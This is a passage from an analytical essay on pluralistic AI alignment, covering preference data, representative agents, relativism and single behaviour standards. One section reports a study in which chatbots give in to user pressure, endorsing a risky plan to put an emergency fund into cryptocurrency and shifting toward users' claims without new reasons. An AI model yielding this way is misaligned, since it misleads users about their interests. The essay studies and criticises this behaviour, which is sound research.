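The theorem's strongest conclusion, that a valid test has zero probability, depends on treating every possible world that fits the data as equally likely. Nickel argues that any further assumption would itself need testing, and the same data can't test it. But a uniform distribution over unlimited possibilities doesn't exist, so the proof spreads the probability over larger and larger regions. This lets unobserved preferences become arbitrarily extreme, but film ratings only run from one to five stars. If one missing rating were equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, a guess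 of three would be within half a star a quarter of the time. Some worlds are also more plausible than others. For example, someone who loved nine westerns is unlikely to hate the tenth.

Nickel found 100 possible worlds of rank 50 that all fit the MovieLens ratings closely. For half of the missing ratings, the largest disagreement between worlds was more than 77% of the rating scale. The search was designed to push the worlds apart, so the result shows how much they can differ rather than how much they are likely to. It still shows that sparse ratings don't determine the missing ones, so a developer who trusts the test is relying on assumptions that the test can't check.

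The paper covers recommender systems and question answering, so applying it to alignment data is an extrapolation. A preference dataset can be seen as a similar table, with annotators as rows and possible answers as columns. But developers can assign prompts to annotators, as Nickel and colleagues did for part of Community Alignment, so they need not rely on passively collected data. Reward models also take the text of the answers as input, so they can use similarities between answers that a table of ratings leaves out.

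The amount of data needed also depends on the aim. The social choice survey reports that two comparisons per annotator can recover the mix of preference types in a population, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. That could be enough for a model meant to match the population as a whole. But a developer would still not know what each person wants on every subject, which is closer to the problem in Nickel's theorem.

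As a remedy, Nickel proposes participatory data curation, in which many people help to gather the data instead of one central organisation. The theorem suggests that new observations should either bring more users and items into the k-core or raise the level of complexity at which the whole table can be tested. For MovieLens, this would mean seeking more ratings from homemakers rather than from people who have already rated hundreds of films. Nickel leaves the design of such a system to future work. The scale is daunting, since more than 9.9 million items in the ten-million-item example have fewer than 100 observations.

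Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, propose asking less of each person by having an AI agent interview them about a policy question and then represent them in a discussion with other agents. In an experiment, 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities by joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent, or giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The other participants in the discussions were agents playing invented people, so the study did not test how well the method would represent a real community.

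Using agents also brings back the problem of aggregation. In 5,947 simulated discussions, people got a budget closer to their wishes if they told their agent to write more, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those running on Claude Opus 5. Anthis and colleagues had earlier asked agents to draft policies in words, but the agents agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces a choice between priorities.

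An interview is at least active data collection, since the agent can ask about whatever it doesn't know. But once the discussion starts, the agent has to guess its client's views on anything the interview didn't cover. It could represent someone in hundreds of discussions without learning anything more about what that person wants, unless it goes back and asks.

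## Whether disagreement justifies a pluralistic target, and the charge of relativism

Even complete data on what everyone prefers would not show that a chatbot ought to give it to them. That takes a moral argument, which Nickel's papers never set out in full. Pieced together from those papers and the work around them, it runs as follows:

1. Users hold conflicting values.
2. A model with one averaged target serves some of them systematically worse than others.
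3. Where the disagreement is reasonable, this is unfair or illegitimate.
4. Developers can build models that do better.
5. So models should be able to reflect users' differing values.

Zhang and colleagues say that preferences conflict, and their survey supports this. The models they test match only 41% of preference scores, and they take this to suggest that many people lack representation. That comes close to saying that averaging serves some people worse. On feasibility, they claim only that better candidate answers help models learn diverse preferences. They don't argue that averaging is unfair. Revel and colleagues come closer to that argument, because they fault any ranking that leaves a large like-minded group with nothing it approves of, but they are writing about comment sections.

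The moral premise comes mainly from other work. Sorensen and colleagues argue that many modern societies value accepting competing perspectives for its own sake, and that AI systems should support human diversity. One of the philosophers they cite, John Rawls, held that people who reason carefully and in good faith will still disagree about religion and morality if they are free to do so. He called this reasonable pluralism, and concluded from it that a state may use its power only on basic terms that all citizens could reasonably be expected to accept.

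Rawls was writing about states, whereas an unhappy chatbot user can switch to another company, so his conclusion applies to chatbots only if switching is difficult or pointless. The survey of 21 models suggests that someone who wants traditional answers would gain little by switching, because the chatbots' defaults are much the same. But Rawls also wanted citizens of different faiths to share one set of political principles, so a follower of his could accept a common standard for a chatbot's most important conduct and leave the rest to users.

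### From "people differ" to "models should differ"

Disagreement alone doesn't justify different treatment. Drivers disagree about how fast to go, but a road needs one speed limit. A chatbot can write a religious wedding toast for one user and a secular one for another without harming anyone else. But a user's preference can't settle whether it should write a threatening letter, because the letter would harm the person who receives it.

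It also matters whether averaging keeps disappointing the same people. If those who dislike the average wedding toast are happy with the average travel tips, averaging is rather like taking turns. Movva and colleagues found that some of an annotator's choices help to predict the others, which suggests that tastes are stable enough for some people to lose out repeatedly. But some of those stable tastes were about formatting, and seeing too many bullet points is weak grounds for a complaint of unfairness.

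Even a user with a strong complaint may not need a model with different values. A chatbot could reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" by asking what kind of support would help. This one rule for everybody would still let it give spiritual comfort to those who want it, although some grieving people would rather not answer a question first. The argument therefore requires only that models can respond to different values, and a single set of rules might achieve that.

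### Three charges of relativism

Relativism can mean that no value is better than any other. By contrast, pluralism in the sense used by Isaiah Berlin, another philosopher whom Sorensen and colleagues cite, is the view that several values can be genuine and still conflict, with no single correct ranking of them. Liberty and equality may both be worth having even if no society can maximize both. It doesn't follow that cruelty is worth having because some people enjoy it. The argument above also depends on unfairness being wrong, which a consistent relativist could offer only as one opinion among others.

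Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Positive Alignment*. They want AI to help people flourish without imposing one idea of a good life, but they reject a "naïve moral relativism" that would satisfy preferences whether or not they are appropriate. They are concerned with who decides. For instance, a user might authorise a chatbot to hold them to their long-term goals, which differs from a company choosing those goals for them.

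A more practical charge is that a model built to reflect users' values must serve harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues do not recommend steering models towards every preference, or deploying models optimised solely for any of the four values in their experiments. They refer to a 2024 article on the benefits, risks and bounds of personalised alignment, in which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues warn that unlimited personalisation could reinforce prejudices, invade privacy and exploit vulnerable people. In earlier work, Kirk and colleagues proposed letting users tailor a model within limits set by governments and by the organisation providing it.

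Sorensen and colleagues would likewise let developers rule out some attributes, such as hate speech. They note that a model matching a population's views would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and suggest screening out unreasonable answers to prevent this.

These replies answer the charge in principle, but the value dimensions are too broad to separate acceptable preferences from harmful ones. Steering a model towards survival values, as the judge in the experiments defined them, could produce intolerance as well as practical advice about money.

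The remaining charge is that pluralism makes facts negotiable. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones, and would have a model present several views only when a question has no established correct answer. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples involves both kinds of question. A user asks whether organic food is "better and healthier" than genetically modified food. A small Llama model, steered towards secular-rational values, replied that there is a scientific consensus that modified food is safe, and that the choice depended on the user's priorities, such as sustainability or affordability. A pluralistic model could vary its advice on priorities without changing what it says about safety.

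The definitions are less secure than the example because they treat wide agreement as enough to make an answer reasonable. A popular falsehood could pass unless somebody had already ruled that the question has a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues' win rates don't resolve this problem. Their judge compared the values in two answers, not their accuracy, so a model could score well on traditional values while getting more facts wrong.

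### Agreeing with each user in turn

A model could also respect everyone's values in a way that leaves nobody exposed to disagreement. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that this happens when models are sycophantic, tending to agree with whoever they are talking to. If a chatbot supports a policy when talking to people who favor it and opposes it when talking to people who don't, its answers as a whole match the range of public opinion, but each user hears only their own view.

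They illustrate the problem with a user who plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The model warns that the money might lose its value just when the user needs it. The user replies that the model is too cautious, without offering a new argument, and the model endorses the plan. Both views appear in the conversation, so it would pass a test that only counted perspectives.

For their experiment, they wrote 198 short conversations on subjects such as health, finance and personal relationships. In each, the user made a claim involving values and then insisted on a stronger version of it without adding evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's position in 73.2% of the conversations. GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of a subset of 100. Human coders judged that only 18.4% of Claude's revisions, and 11.2% of GPT-4o's, rested on new reasons rather than pressure.

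Vishwarupe and colleagues call the study illustrative, and there are reasons to agree. They wrote the prompts to apply pressure, so the rates don't describe ordinary use, and both models are now old. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, and in those cases moving towards the user may have been an improvement. One of the main results also appears to contain an error. Each conversation gets an overall score from 0 to 1, which is zero unless the model's second reply acknowledges the limits of its perspective. Only 11.6% of Claude's second replies did so, so its average score can't exceed 0.116, but the published average is 0.21.

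The simpler finding, that models often give in to pressure, doesn't depend on that score. This is especially serious for steerable models, because a system that adapts to its user's values must be able to tell a value from a mistake or a passing mood. Both models resisted pressure best on questions with checkable answers and worst on personal and professional matters, where values matter more. A pluralistic model could do better by helping in the way the user wants while mentioning that others see the matter differently. Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't test for this, since they reward a model for moving towards a chosen value and never for mentioning another view.

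### Who sets the limits

Most of these replies rely on a limit, whether bounds on personalisation, an acceptable range of attributes or a class of reasonable answers. Somebody has to set that limit, and it then becomes a target that everyone shares. Suppose 60% of users would allow a chatbot to write jokes about religion and 40% think it should never do so. Even the seemingly neutral policy of letting each user choose would favour the 60%, because the others object to anyone getting the jokes.

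Pluralism therefore can make the shared target smaller but can't remove it. Making it smaller would still be worthwhile if people agree more about threats and fraud than about wedding toasts, which they probably do. Nickel's papers offer little evidence on whether they do, because Community Alignment's shared prompts leave out subjects such as politics and human rights, where people would be most likely to dispute the limits.

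Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, would divide the decision among many authorities, an arrangement called polycentric governance, a term associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom. They point out that societies function despite deep disagreement because they manage conflict through institutions such as courts and legislatures, and they doubt that AI needs everyone to share the same values. In their proposal, a company supplies a base model and remains responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards, while communities and app developers adapt copies of it. A comedy-writing assistant for a religiously conservative country would have different standards from one for a secular country, and users would choose the version that suited them.

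This makes it less urgent for any one model to represent everybody. The base model's provider still controls a shared minimum, though, and Leibo and colleagues admit that the boundary will be hard to draw. They give the example of an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They write that there is no single answer to whether the provider should step in, and that it will depend on the circumstances and the law. They also don't think that giving everyone a personal model would help much, because societies can usually tolerate one eccentric individual but find it much harder to tolerate a whole group that a larger group considers unacceptable.

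The proposal also works best if users can change communities easily, which people with friends or work in one community may not be able to do. A community that adapted its copy using independently sampled answers would face the problem that Zhang and colleagues found, because the answers its members preferred might never appear. Decentralisation would therefore need the group's data collection methods as much as a single pluralistic model does.

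A deeper difficulty is that collecting preferences may not give anyone the right to act on them. MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) summarises an article by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, who examine crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods provides enough justification for a morally controversial answer or enough political legitimacy for giving it.

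A large survey can establish that most people favour an answer without showing that the answer is right. Answering the survey also doesn't mean that people have agreed to let a company apply the results to them. More representative annotators would improve the description of what people want, but they would not solve either problem. Community Alignment's annotators were paid to choose between answers, and nobody elected them to decide how chatbots should treat everyone else. The argument counts equally against a company that writes one standard for all its users, so it does not favour the averaged target.

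### The case for a single standard

A single standard has advantages even if it isn't the morally correct one. Two people who ask the same question about a dangerous drug interaction should get the same warning. If the warning is wrong, investigators can compare it with a published rule and know which company to hold responsible, which would be harder with thousands of community versions. Some safety rules also work only if they apply to everyone, because a person who wants help with a crime would choose a version without the rule.

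Such a standard need not require models to give everyone the same answer. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is an example. Under the October 2026 version, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest signal of what they value.

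The document has one author, so Schuster and Kilov's objection to written principles applies to its boundaries. A model also can't learn from it what an individual values when the instructions are as brief as "I'm struggling with a loss". The model still needs some idea of the replies different people might want, which is the kind of information Community Alignment contains. A company could therefore use both a single written standard and more varied preference data.

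Supporters of a single standard may still worry that including more people's judgements will make models less safe. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They collected 27,375 ratings, with about three people rating each reply. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of combining the ratings, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results.

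| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| First person's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive approaches improve safety, and emphasise that keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority vote. But it worked only about 6% better than averaging, a difference they treat as negligible. Requiring full agreement may have worked poorly partly because it left too little data, since people disagreed about roughly six replies in seven. All five methods also trained a model towards a single target, so the experiment shows that discarding minority ratings is a poor way to build such a target, but doesn't test a model that treats different users differently.

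The choice of raters made a smaller difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. These comparisons depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard. Conservatives had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than liberals did, so they might not agree that the model trained on their ratings was worse. People within each group also disagreed considerably. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A separate model for each group would therefore still average over many differences.

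The clearest trade-off came from training on two qualities at once. Training on toxicity alone cut the toxicity score by 0.243, while training on toxicity and emotional awareness together cut it by 0.159, about a third less. Emotional awareness rose by 0.084 instead of 0.068, but that difference could be due to chance.
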